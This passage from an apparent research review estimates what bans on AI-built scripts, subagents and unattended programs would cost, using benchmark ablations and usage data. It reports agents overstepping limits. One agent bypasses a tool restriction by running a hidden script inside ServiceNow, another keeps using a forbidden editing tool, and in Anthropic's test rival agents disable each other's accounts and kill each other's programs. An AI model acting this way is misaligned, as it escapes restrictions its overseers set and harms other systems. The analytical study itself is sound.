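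In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closer to removing scripts. Their agent operates a desktop computer entirely by typing commands. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 67.9% of the available credit and fully completed 27.6% of the tasks. They then instructed it not to create or change files from the command line, though it could still run commands, analyse data in memory and edit documents with the mouse and keyboard. Its credit fell to 55.5% and its full completions to 15.5%.

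The instruction removed saved scripts, stored notes and direct document editing together, so scripts account for only some of the 12 points. The unrestricted agent saved code in 89 of the 105 tasks. In one, it had to find certain medical records among the files on a desktop, so it wrote a script that combined all the images into one picture to inspect them together. But it used only a quarter of its 776 saved programs more than once, and most were closer to a long instruction than to a lasting tool.

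Lu and colleagues' agent was also at a disadvantage because they had designed it around files. The official OSWorld result for the same model comes from an agent designed to work through the screen, which earned 62.7% of the credit and completed 27.3% of the tasks, almost as many as the unrestricted agent. How much usefulness a ban sacrifices depends on the best permitted alternative. If that is the screen-based agent, the loss is about 5 points of credit and hardly any completed tasks. However, the screen-based agent cost $13.90 per task, compared with $4.40 for the unrestricted agent, though a cut in the model's price explains a little of this difference. The screen-based agent may also have used code, since recent models tend to act through programs even when their designers give them only a mouse and keyboard.

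### Removing everything except code

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, ran the opposite experiment. They gave two commercial coding agents, Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5), a single tool that runs code in a session that keeps earlier results. They compared this setup with two others: each agent's normal tools, and a command line plus a few tools for reading files. The agents attempted 93 computing tasks, such as processing data, and 100 software repairs from SWE-bench, three times each. The table compares the code-only setup with the cheaper of the other two.

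| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost | Is the cost difference statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Claude Code | none | −24.6% | Yes |
| Computing | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% | No |
| Software repair | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% | No |
| Software repair | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% | Yes |

None of the changes in pass rate was statistically significant. Codex saved money on repairs because it could put several lookups into one script, making 17.1 tool calls per run instead of 22.9, and because its scripts trimmed very long outputs before the model read them. Claude Code had to write a program for every file edit, which increased the text it wrote by 40%. Its extra cost came largely from tasks on which some runs failed. On the 49 repairs that it usually solved with every set of tools, the cost difference shrank to 4.1%.

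Every agent in this comparison could run code, and the other tools, including Claude Code's built-in subagents, added nothing measurable to the pass rate. This is what one would expect if code provides most of the value of a larger set of tools. Since no agent went without code, the results don't measure the loss from forbidding it.

Yang and colleagues also collected some evidence on how well an instruction can enforce a restriction. Codex has no switch for disabling its special editing tool, so they told it not to use the tool. In an audit of 110 repair runs, the code-only agent used the tool 4 times, while the normal agent used it 344 times. A developer could ban a planner from building autonomous components in the same way, but the planner often won't have an easy alternative, as Codex did.

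Code is a poorer substitute for specialised tools. *SimuVerity* (2026) tests agents on building models in Simulink, a program for simulating machines and control systems. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted ten tasks using only batch runs of code, without the specialised tools for building and checking models. It scored lower on eight of them than it had with those tools, and no more than 60% of its attempts passed any of the preliminary checks. The true loss is likely to be smaller, because the researchers had picked tasks on which the agent did well with the full set of tools, and some of that success was probably luck.

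### Office tasks that need no scripts

Many plans concern office work rather than programming. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 729 tasks, such as creating records, ordering equipment and filtering lists, in three business systems (ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext). One agent chose from a fixed catalogue of tools, another used a web browser, and a third had a terminal and a place to store files. The terminal agent did far better than the catalogue agent, and about as well as the browser agent at a fraction of the cost.

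Another experiment in the same work suggests that scripts are less valuable than these results seem to show. Bechard and colleagues built a fourth agent with no terminal and no files. It could send any request to the business system, but only one at a time.

| Agent | Success, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cost per task | Success, Claude Opus 4.6 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed catalogue of tools | 32.9% | $0.51 | 39.2% | $0.58 |
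| Web browser | 72.2% | $3.29 | 79.9% | $3.97 |
| Terminal and files | 72.7% | $0.56 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| Single requests, no scripts | 73.5% | $0.15 | 79.2% | $0.25 |

Removing scripts did not lower the success rate and made the work much cheaper. The terminal agent had hardly used them. On ServiceNow with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 97.3% of its commands were requests to the system's interface. Its advantage over the catalogue agent came mainly from its ability to make any request, while the catalogue covered only some.

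Bechard and colleagues expect scripts to matter more for jobs that return too much data to read at once and for bulk work, where an agent without scripts needs a separate step for every record. Their tasks seldom involve either. As a rough rule, then, the wide ban should do little harm when a plan contains a handful of different steps, such as setting up one new employee's accounts, and a lot when it contains thousands of similar ones, as with the 10,000 product pages.

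On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the catalogue agent needed data that none of its tools could reach, so it got around the restriction by creating a script inside ServiceNow and running it there. Bechard and colleagues point out that the narrower tools had led the agent to use a form of code that is harder to audit. A wide ban enforced only by checking for code files would miss such programs, because business software has many places to put a rule or formula that acts like a program.

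### Tools that outlast the task

*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) describes the tools of Live-SWE-agent and similar systems as typically short-lived, unlike the lasting components that the ban is mainly about. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that making tools is most valuable when it turns the solution to one problem into a procedure an agent can reuse. If so, experiments that stop after each task miss much of the value. The survey also warns that a growing collection of tools can make an agent more brittle unless someone validates them.

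Bechard and colleagues tested reuse by letting the terminal agent save what it had learned in a folder and use it in later tasks. On ServiceNow, the average cost of a task fell by 43.7% and the success rate rose by 3.4 points. On the less widely known ERPNext, cost fell by 23.9% and the success rate rose by 5.3 points. The folder made little difference on GitLab, whose interface was already familiar to the model. They ran each sequence of tasks only once, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

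Most of what the agent saved was written advice, such as which fields a form requires and which settings do the opposite of what their names suggest. Even under the wide ban, a planner may write instructions for people, so a firm could keep the part of the benefit that comes from this advice.

Written advice is not always enough. In *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent studied records of past work and rewrote tools that other agents share. The rewritten tools raised the task completion rate by 7.25 points in a simulation of a telephone company's customer service. One improvement was a tool that reported a customer's remaining data, so the agent no longer had to work it out. Results were substantially worse when the coding agent could change only the tools' descriptions and not their code, though this version also received less information about past failures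 at the start.

These tools stay in use after their author has finished, so they resemble the components a planner might recommend more closely than a throwaway search script does. But they run only when an agent calls them. Bechard and colleagues mention one task that would produce an autonomous component, a workflow that looks up one employee's urgent incidents every day and emails him the details. They give it as an example of something easier to build in a browser than from a terminal, and it is not among their 729 tasks. A test of the middle ban would need many tasks like it.

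### When the answer is a program

Scores "with tools" on general knowledge tests often combine web search with code, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. BenchCAD allows a cleaner comparison. The model sees four drawings of a solid object and must write a program that reproduces its shape. The score measures how much the two shapes overlap, and a program that doesn't run gets zero.

Lu and colleagues report official GPT-5.5 scores of 44.4% with a single reply and no chance to run its program, and 55.8% with a sandbox in which it could run the program, measure the result and revise. The sandbox supplied the drawings and design software, so the gain came from running code and having more than one try, not from search. In Lu and colleagues' own system, the same model scored 79.0% on a sample of 212 objects, compared with 43.8% for a single reply. Running code therefore added about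 11 points in one system and 35 in the other, so any single figure for the loss is unreliable.

Both conditions let the model write a program. Under a ban on all code, the model would score zero, because the program is the answer. A firm that needs the part would lose less, since a designer could draw it by hand, but the firm would pay for the designer's hours. It would also gain very little safety, because a program that describes the shape of a bracket does nothing after someone has run it. The narrow and middle bans would both allow such a program.

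AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, goes further by searching through possible programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. No person could write and score versions as quickly. A planner under the ban could still run such a search, but it might not be allowed to hand over the programs it found.

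AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain matrices with fewer multiplications. Mathematicians can write this method out as formulas and check it, so even the wide ban might allow it. AlphaEvolve also found a rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres all day without anyone approving each decision. The narrow ban would allow this rule, but the middle ban would forbid it, and people could not assign the jobs by hand. Google already had a scheduler, so it would have lost only the improvement. A firm with no earlier software would lose the entire benefit.

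## Experiments that remove subagents

Scripts help little with items that someone has to read to understand, such as the suppliers' notices in the product-pages example. The competitive disadvantage from the narrow ban therefore depends on how much agents add for people who already have scripts.

Most experiments on this question compare one agent with several. They therefore test a milder rule than any of the three versions of the ban. Under this rule, the subagent ban, a plan may include an agent, but that agent may not start others. The narrow ban also rules out the first agent, so the competitive disadvantage it creates is at least as large and usually larger.

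### How an agent delegates

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among subagents. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that specifies each subagent's instruction, the background information the subagent needs, the tools it may use and the model that runs it. The subagent works in its own context window. The orchestrator gets back a summary of the result, any files the subagent made and any error messages, and then either starts another subagent or gives its final answer.

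Delegation saves time because subagents can work at the same time. It also gives each subagent a fresh context, which helps because models tend to make more mistakes as their context fills up. But every handover can lose information, and writing and reading instructions uses computing power that could have gone into the task.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, calculate when the fresh context is worth the handover. They define the loss of a step that fails with probability ε as g = −ln(1 − ε). Losses add across steps, and a task with total loss G succeeds with probability e^(−G).

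Their illustration is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. They assume that

g = 0.002 + 0.000005 × (tokens in the context)

so the chance of a mistake is about 1% on the first transaction and 5% by the 22nd. A handover replaces the history with a 300-token summary and adds a loss of 0.02, which is roughly a 2% chance of spoiling the task. With these assumptions, and a fresh agent after every five transactions, the chances of finishing without a mistake are:

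| Transactions | One agent throughout | Fresh agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |

If a long context did no harm, the handovers would only make results worse. Anchan and Sen chose these numbers for illustration, but they also measured both effects for one model on a real ledger task. From those measurements they predicted that splitting would do better beyond about ten transactions. Splitting did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time.

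This calculation doesn't require the fresh agent to be a different one. The subagent ban would allow a single agent to write itself a summary, clear its context and carry on. That agent would get much of the benefit, but not all, because it would lose details, as the OpenSage agent did when it had to rely on such summaries.

The losses at handover can be large. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) altered figures in the documents for 11 company reviews to create 73 contradictions between documents. They then asked three models to write reports on anything suspicious under three rules, with about the same spending for each.

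| Rule | Agents read both conflicting figures | Report identified the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No subagents | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Subagents optional | 62.8% | 24.2% |
| Subagents required | 68.7% | 13.2% |

When subagents were required, they did all the reading and the orchestrator saw only their reports. The subagents read more of the conflicting pairs of figures than a single agent did, but they reported both figures for only 35.2% of the pairs they had read. When one subagent had read both figures, the system did better than a single agent on the same cases, catching 34.2% of the conflicts compared with 22.5%. When the two figures went to different subagents, it did worse, catching 10.0% compared with 18.9%.

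The optional rule is the better guide to the effect of a subagent ban, because an agent without the ban can choose to delegate only when that seems useful. Banning subagents would lower detection by a third, from 24.2% to 16.2%. More than half of this drop comes from Claude Haiku 5.5, which used subagents in every run and caught 30.1% of the conflicts with them and 15.8% without. The two GPT models delegated in fewer than half of their runs. Their subagents reported both figures for only 1 conflict in 146, so these models' smaller gains probably had another cause.

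### Recursive Language Models

The narrow ban has to distinguish scripts from agents, and one set of experiments moves from scripts to agents in small steps. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text outside the model's context window. The model receives only the text's length and opening, and writes code to search the rest or split it.

At depth zero, the model has only this code. At depth one, the code can also send text to another model and store the reply. This call can run in a loop, so a few lines of code can send a thousand passages to a model, each in a separate call with the same question. At depth two or more, the called model can write code and make its own calls, which makes it a subagent.

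The table gives scores in per cent for GPT-5, which used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls.

| Version | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Scripts (depth 0) | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Scripts and model calls (depth 1) | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Scripts and subagents (depth 2) | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
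| Scripts and subagents (depth 3) | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about large collections of code, and BrowseComp-Plus asks questions whose answers are in a few of 1,000 documents. Many of these texts are too long for GPT-5's context window of 272,000 tokens, which explains the model's low scores when used alone. Scripts solve most of this problem by finding the relevant passages for the model to read.

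OOLONG, by contrast, requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list by its meaning and then count or compare the classes. A script cannot tell what an entry means, so without model calls the model searched for keywords and did worse than when it read the list directly. Adding model calls let it classify the entries one by one and raised its score by 20 points. The questions in OOLONG-Pairs are about pairs of entries, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. Scripts and model calls both help a great deal on this task.

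It is unclear whether the narrow ban would forbid model calls. A model that receives one passage and returns one label doesn't take a series of actions, and the program around it decides what happens next, so it isn't an agent in the usual sense. If the ban allows such calls, the score drops only from the best in the table to the score at depth one. If it forbids them, the best permitted version is GPT-5 alone or GPT-5 with scripts, whichever scores higher.

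| Points lost | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on subagents, model calls allowed | 4.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| Ban on subagents and model calls | 8.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 32.1 |

Most of these losses are small if the ban allows model calls, and they are probably overestimates, because picking the best depth after seeing the results favours lucky scores. The 18-point loss on OOLONG-Pairs was measured on 20 questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0% when it could read the documents from a file, higher than any version in the table. Whether scripts may call models therefore affects the losses from a narrow ban at least as much as whether subagents are allowed.

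Extra model calls can lower a weaker model's score. Qwen3-Coder scored 66% on CodeQA with scripts alone, 56% with model calls, and 54% and 44% at depths two and three, while the average cost per question rose from $0.18 to $1.65. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute the decline to errors in the model's code, which spread to the calls it made. They also had to warn Qwen3-Coder against making too many calls, because it otherwise made thousands for basic tasks. However, its score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 44.7% at depth one to 68.0% at depth two.

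*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the work with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found that a second level made results worse. On OOLONG, DeepSeek fell from 42.1% at depth one to 33.7% at depth two, and Kimi fell from 60.0% to 55.0%. Kimi scored highest, 86.6%, with no code or calls. When Wang asked DeepSeek to find the "magic numbers" hidden in a text, one depth-two run returned the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead of using the text.

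Each condition had 20 questions, run once, so Kimi's five-point drop amounts to one question. Wang also didn't test scripts alone, so the results can't separate the effect of code from the effect of calls. The clearest finding is that DeepSeek became slower, taking 3.6 seconds to find a phrase in a text by itself, 89.3 seconds at depth one and 344.5 seconds at depth two. Some of this delay may come from the software, since the original version made its calls one after another.

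### One agent or several on the same budget

Teams of agents often do more work than a single agent, which may explain part of their advantage. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens. They tested five kinds of team with three families of models on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent did as well or better unless something had damaged its ability to use its context. They had predicted this from information theory. A summary can't contain more information about the original material than the material itself, so an agent that reads everything and uses all of it gains nothing from other agents' summaries.

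Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of tasks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement of agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, agents in decentralised teams discussed the task as equals, and hybrid teams combined the two. Independent agents never communicated, and a final step joined their answers. Each team had the same total number of steps as a single agent working alone.

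| Tasks | One agent | Centralised team | Best team | Loss if teams are forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralised) | 28.2 points |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (decentralised) | 2.9 points |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) | 0.6 points |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) | none |
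| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) | none |
| Office work (WorkBench) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralised) | 3.5 points |

Kim and colleagues report changes relative to the single agent's score. The largest gain they report for the centralised team is +80.8%, on financial research, and the worst result is −70.0%, for independent agents on PlanCraft. The average over all teams and tasks is −0.3%. This average is a poor guide to the effect of a subagent ban, because a designer who is free to choose will use one agent wherever a team does worse. A ban lowers the designer's score only where a team does better, as the superset proof implies. In these results, it would lower the score by less than one point on half of the task sets and by a large amount on one.

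The records of individual runs show why. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but the recipe took one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work. In financial research, by contrast, one agent could read the news and regulatory decisions, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess how a merger would affect operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and covered each in less depth.

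Kim and colleagues use a statistical model of all 260 results to estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The results in the table fit this estimate only loosely. Single-agent success on office work was well above the threshold, yet a decentralised team still improved it, while command-line work was below the threshold and gained almost nothing. The model explained 37% of the variation in results held out for testing, and the figures for software repair and command-line work came from only 20 tasks each.

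If the threshold is roughly right, the subagent ban becomes less of a disadvantage on any given task as models improve. This contradicts the expectation that bans on components will hurt the strongest planners most. *MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency when only the model behind the subagents was changed. With a weak model, teams beat a single agent on most kinds of problem, except those that formed one long chain. With a stronger model, most of the gains disappeared. Teams kept a large advantage only when the researchers planted false statements in the problem, because the single agent tended to accept the statements and the team checked them.

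But better models also encourage people to attempt harder work. A firm whose agent can now check one contract reliably may ask it to review every contract in a merger, and its success rate on that task may be below 45% again. The threshold is therefore a better guide to last year's tasks than to the ones people will want done next.

Ruan and colleagues' results seem to contradict all this. With Gemini 3 Flash, their orchestrator solved 82% of the software repairs they tried, while the best of the other systems solved 64%. It also did much better on command-line work. But they compared whole systems and did not test their own without delegation. The other systems solved between 22% and 64% of the repairs with the same model, so design matters a lot apart from delegation. When each system had three attempts at a repair, the orchestrator led the best competitor by only 86% to 85%.

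### Forty-five agents searching for vulnerabilities

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of organizing agents to find security flaws in open-source software, a task that is easy to divide. In the first, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview examined 15 projects. Each had its own computer and the same instructions. They shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and could search wherever they liked. In the second, agents worked independently, each on a section of code that the researchers had assigned to it.

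The coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3 per million. But roughly half of the 266 were outside the core parts of the projects, where the independent agents had not been told to look. When Anthropic counted only vulnerabilities in the core code, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per vulnerability. Most of the apparent benefit of coordination therefore came from searching where flaws were easier to find.

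A single agent could have that freedom too. Both arrangements used many agents, so the experiment doesn't show what one agent would have found with 27 million tokens. It might have found nearly as many vulnerabilities, since missing one doesn't stop an agent from finding the next, but it would have taken far longer. It might also have found a less varied set. The coordinating agents missed 9 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens.

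Agents coordinated badly when their work was connected. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, and all the games were poor. Teams of 80 agents running two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were merged, often because they conflicted. Newer models mostly avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and had most of its changes merged. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

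In another test, Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong choice, but each agent also had private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The groups had no orchestrator, so this is not quite a test of subagents, but it isolates the effect of dividing information among agents.

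These losses and gains don't account for the harm that multiple agents can do and a single agent would not. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same software in three different programming languages, without telling them about each other. The agents assumed sabotage and retaliated by disabling one another's accounts and writing scripts that kept shutting down their rivals' programs. In 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed to a truce, but in most runs with the two oldest models, the conflict ended by force or didn't end. A planner that proposes several agents for a firm would have to prevent such conflicts, and the subagent ban wouldn't stop people from starting conflicting agents themselves.

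### Which tasks divide well

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn the contrast between financial research and crafting into a test. They draw a task as a graph, with a point for each step and an arrow from each step to any later step that needs its result. An arrow is called a bridge if it is the only link between two parts of the graph. They propose handing work to a subagent only at a bridge, where only one result has to be passed on.

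Splitting a task at a bridge also saves tokens. Suppose a task has 100 steps of equal length and the agent rereads its whole history before each one. A single agent rereads 0 + 1 + … + 99 = 4,950 steps. If two agents do 50 steps each, each rereads 1,225. Before each of its steps, the second agent also rereads the one result it received from the first, which adds 50. The total is 2,500, about half as much. If the second half needs many results from the first, the split saves less, and a summary is less likely to contain them all.

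They tried this on four sets of tasks with two models and at most four agents. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the scores were:

| Tasks | One agent | Three existing methods for teams | Subagents only at predicted bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing a whole software project | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday office and personal tasks | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

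The programming tasks had few bridges, and a single agent did best on them. A subagent ban would not lower scores there, but it would lower them by about 3 points on research reports and 12 on everyday tasks. The other model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, followed the same pattern, with a loss of 18 points on everyday tasks. The everyday tasks averaged 2.8 bridges each, which suggests that each has three or four natural parts. With DeepSeek, allowing six agents instead of four lowered the score from 71.8 to 64.0, and letting subagents start their own subagents also lowered it.

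The result on everyday tasks is the most worrying for supporters of a ban, because the loss is large and these tasks are closer than software repairs to what ordinary users ask for. But with GPT-5.6 Luna, the existing methods gained only 0.6 to 4.9 points, far less than the new one, so the value depends heavily on dividing the task in the right place. A product that delegates poorly would lose little from the ban.

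The amount of material matters as well as its structure. In Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *OrchBench*, a model receives a list of up to 1,000 subtasks and their dependencies, and writes a plan that assigns them to agents and says what information each agent should pass on. A simulator then estimates the quality of the result without running any agents. This is unusually close to the situation that the ban addresses, because the model only proposes the agents. When Ren and colleagues gave the same 50 sets of subtasks to one agent and to several, the benefit of having several almost disappeared as the context window grew:

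| Context window of each agent (tokens) | Quality with one agent | Quality with several | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.423 | 0.725 | 0.302 |
| 32,000 | 0.649 | 0.821 | 0.172 |
| 64,000 | 0.792 | 0.852 | 0.060 |
| 128,000 | 0.852 | 0.859 | 0.007 |

The single agent lost information when a small window forced it to compress its notes repeatedly, but it could keep everything in a large one. Adding agents helped only up to a point. Raising the limit from 16 to 64 more than doubled the number of agents in the plans but barely changed the scores. Some plans also became less reliable as they grew. Claude Opus 4.8 specified 98% of the information transfers its plan needed at 500 subtasks but only 44% at 1,000, where Gemini 3.1 Pro still specified them all.

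In the simulator, compression loses information by assumption and a larger window prevents that loss, so the direction of this result follows from the design. Ren and colleagues checked the simulated scores against real runs of Claude Code and found a correlation of 0.816, but across only six models. Removing one model lowers the correlation to 0.421. The exact window size at which subagents stop helping is therefore uncertain, though Anchan and Sen's measurements are consistent with the direction of the result.

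### When a subagent ban is cheap

These results suggest that forbidding subagents is only a small disadvantage if one agent can keep the necessary material in its context window, or if most steps depend on many earlier ones, so the work can't be divided well. They also suggest that it is a large disadvantage if the task has several parts that need judgement, hardly depend on each other and together exceed what one agent can handle well. If the parts are small and alike, such as 10,000 entries to classify, a script that sends each one to a model can do most of what subagents would do, if the ban allows such calls.

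By this rule, the ban should put a planner at a small disadvantage when it repairs a fault in a program and at a large one when it investigates a company before a merger. The product pages fall in between. They are independent of each other and together too long for a context window, but a script could send them to a model one at a time and collect the answers for a clerk.

The rule gives only a minimum for the cost of the narrow ban. One agent can read a supplier's notice as well as ten can, so the subagent ban costs nothing there, but the narrow ban may require a person to read it at $30 an hour. None of these experiments replaced the last agent with a person, so they leave out what would probably be the largest part of the narrow ban's cost.

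These experiments also leave out most of the value of speed. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues gave them the same amount of money, but neither budget included time. If four subagents work in parallel for an hour each and the orchestrator needs 15 minutes to combine their results, the team finishes in an hour and a quarter. A single agent doing the same work takes four hours, with no results to combine. Under a fixed token budget, the two would score equally, or the single agent would score higher because it used no tokens on coordination.

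The experiments that do report time provide little evidence about how much time parallel work saves. The original software for Recursive Language Models made its calls one after another, so it could not save time this way. Ren and colleagues estimated how long each plan would take, but their estimates did not predict how long real runs took.

Experiments with fixed budgets also don't measure how much people would pay to finish sooner. Kim and colleagues estimate that a centralised team needs almost four times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. The extra expense is a poor bargain for a report due next month, but it may be worthwhile for a firm that has to find a flaw in its software before an attacker does.

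Suppose an agent takes ten seconds to read each product page. Reading all 10,000 takes it almost 28 hours, so it can't finish a daily check. Five agents finish in under six hours and use about the same number of tokens. Under the subagent ban, a clerk could start the five agents by hand each morning, and the firm would lose only a few minutes of the clerk's time. This arrangement doesn't work if an agent turns out to need twenty more in the middle of the night.

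## What use of deployed systems shows about the value of automation

Records of how people use AI products give some evidence of how often they want the kinds of task on which scripts and subagents help, which ablations don't measure. Most of these records concern coding agents, which do the work themselves under a person's direction, so they are better evidence of how much people value automation than of what a planner's customers would lose under a ban on autonomous components.

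Coding agents also make it unclear what a narrow ban would cover. Suppose a planner recommends that a firm use a coding agent for ten minutes to write a script. The agent acts during that time without anyone directing each step, so a strict reading of the ban would forbid the recommendation, along with nearly everything else people do with coding agents. A lenient reading would forbid only agents that stay in place after the job, so it would apply only to what coding agents leave behind.

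### Tools for reading and tools for acting

An agent needs tools to do anything beyond writing text. Many developers supply them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format introduced in late 2024. A developer packages one or more tools in a program called an MCP server, which agents connect to. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) searched for public MCP servers on GitHub, where developers share code, and on Smithery, an MCP server registry. Stein then used a language model to remove documentation and unrelated code, which cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

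The model also sorted the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. As a check, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each classified 100 tools, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time.

Action tools make up only 36% of published tools, but their share of developer downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. On servers published by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. This is what Gwern's economic argument predicts, since customers who only wanted advice would have little use for such tools.

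However, the 65% is a poor estimate of what the ban would stop. An agent that changes one line in a file and waits for approval has used an action tool, and as Stein points out, an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it, not on which tools it has. Downloads also count installations, and the calculation treats each one as a use of every tool on the server. Most of the growth came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer, so someone who installs one just to read web pages still adds to the share of actions.

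The figures on who builds MCP servers are more relevant to the ban. In January 2025, 6% of new servers showed signs of AI help in their first month; by February 2026, 62% did. A configuration file for a coding agent was enough for a server to count, so the 62% includes servers that people mostly wrote themselves. Still, AI systems are already helping to build things that other AI systems use. An MCP server usually makes no decisions of its own, so the narrow ban would let a planner recommend one. The middle ban would forbid servers that run continuously to answer calls.

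Many firms already limit automation without a ban. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of people who deploy agents restricted them, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervenes. If they do this because agents still make too many mistakes, the ban puts these firms at little competitive disadvantage today, but the disadvantage will grow as agents improve.

### What people ask a coding agent to do

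Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model classified each transcript by the one activity that best described the session's purpose. The last column below applies the lenient reading, which permits the coding agent and restricts only what it leaves behind.

| Main purpose of the session | Share | What the ban would stop |
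|---|---|---|
| Fixing code | 26% | Wide: all, unless it spares changes to existing software |
| Building something new | 25% | Narrow: programs that contain agents. Middle: also programs that run unattended. Wide: all |
| Deploying, running and monitoring software | 17% | Middle and wide: new pipelines and monitors that run unattended |
| Understanding a system or planning a change | 14% | Nothing |
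| Analysing data, writing documents | 13% | Wide: analysis that needs new code |
| Testing code, orchestrating agents or pipelines | 5% | Narrow: the agents. Middle: also the pipelines. Wide: all |

The narrow ban would affect at most 5% of sessions if none of the new programs contained an agent. Some surely did, but Anthropic did not count them separately. The middle ban could affect up to 47% of sessions, the total for building, running, testing and orchestrating, although many of those sessions must have produced ordinary programs that people open and use. The share affected by the middle ban has probably grown, because deploying and running software rose from 14% of sessions to 21% over the seven months, while fixing code fell from 33% to 19%.

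A category's share of sessions can differ from its share of value. A session that sets up an agent may be worth far more than one that fixes a bug, because the agent keeps working afterwards. If the 5% of sessions in the last row were each worth ten times as much as the others, they would account for about a third of the total value. Anthropic estimated value from what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace. That estimate includes the price of making a program but not what the program earns once it is running.

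The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and which likely includes scheduled and unattended agents. Companies often send Claude requests from their own software through a programming interface. Claims Journal (2025) reported that 77% of this use followed what Anthropic calls automation patterns, with companies often handing over a whole task. A person may still have started each task and read the result, so the 77% doesn't measure unattended work either, but it suggests that the interactive sessions understate how much companies automate.

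In the typical Claude Code session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took around ten actions per request. A planner under the wide ban would reverse these roles, with the AI deciding what to do and people carrying it out. Users would get help with decisions they prefer to make themselves, but would have to do the work they now hand over to Claude. These users chose a product that carries out tasks, so they probably care more about execution than people who go to a chatbot for advice do.

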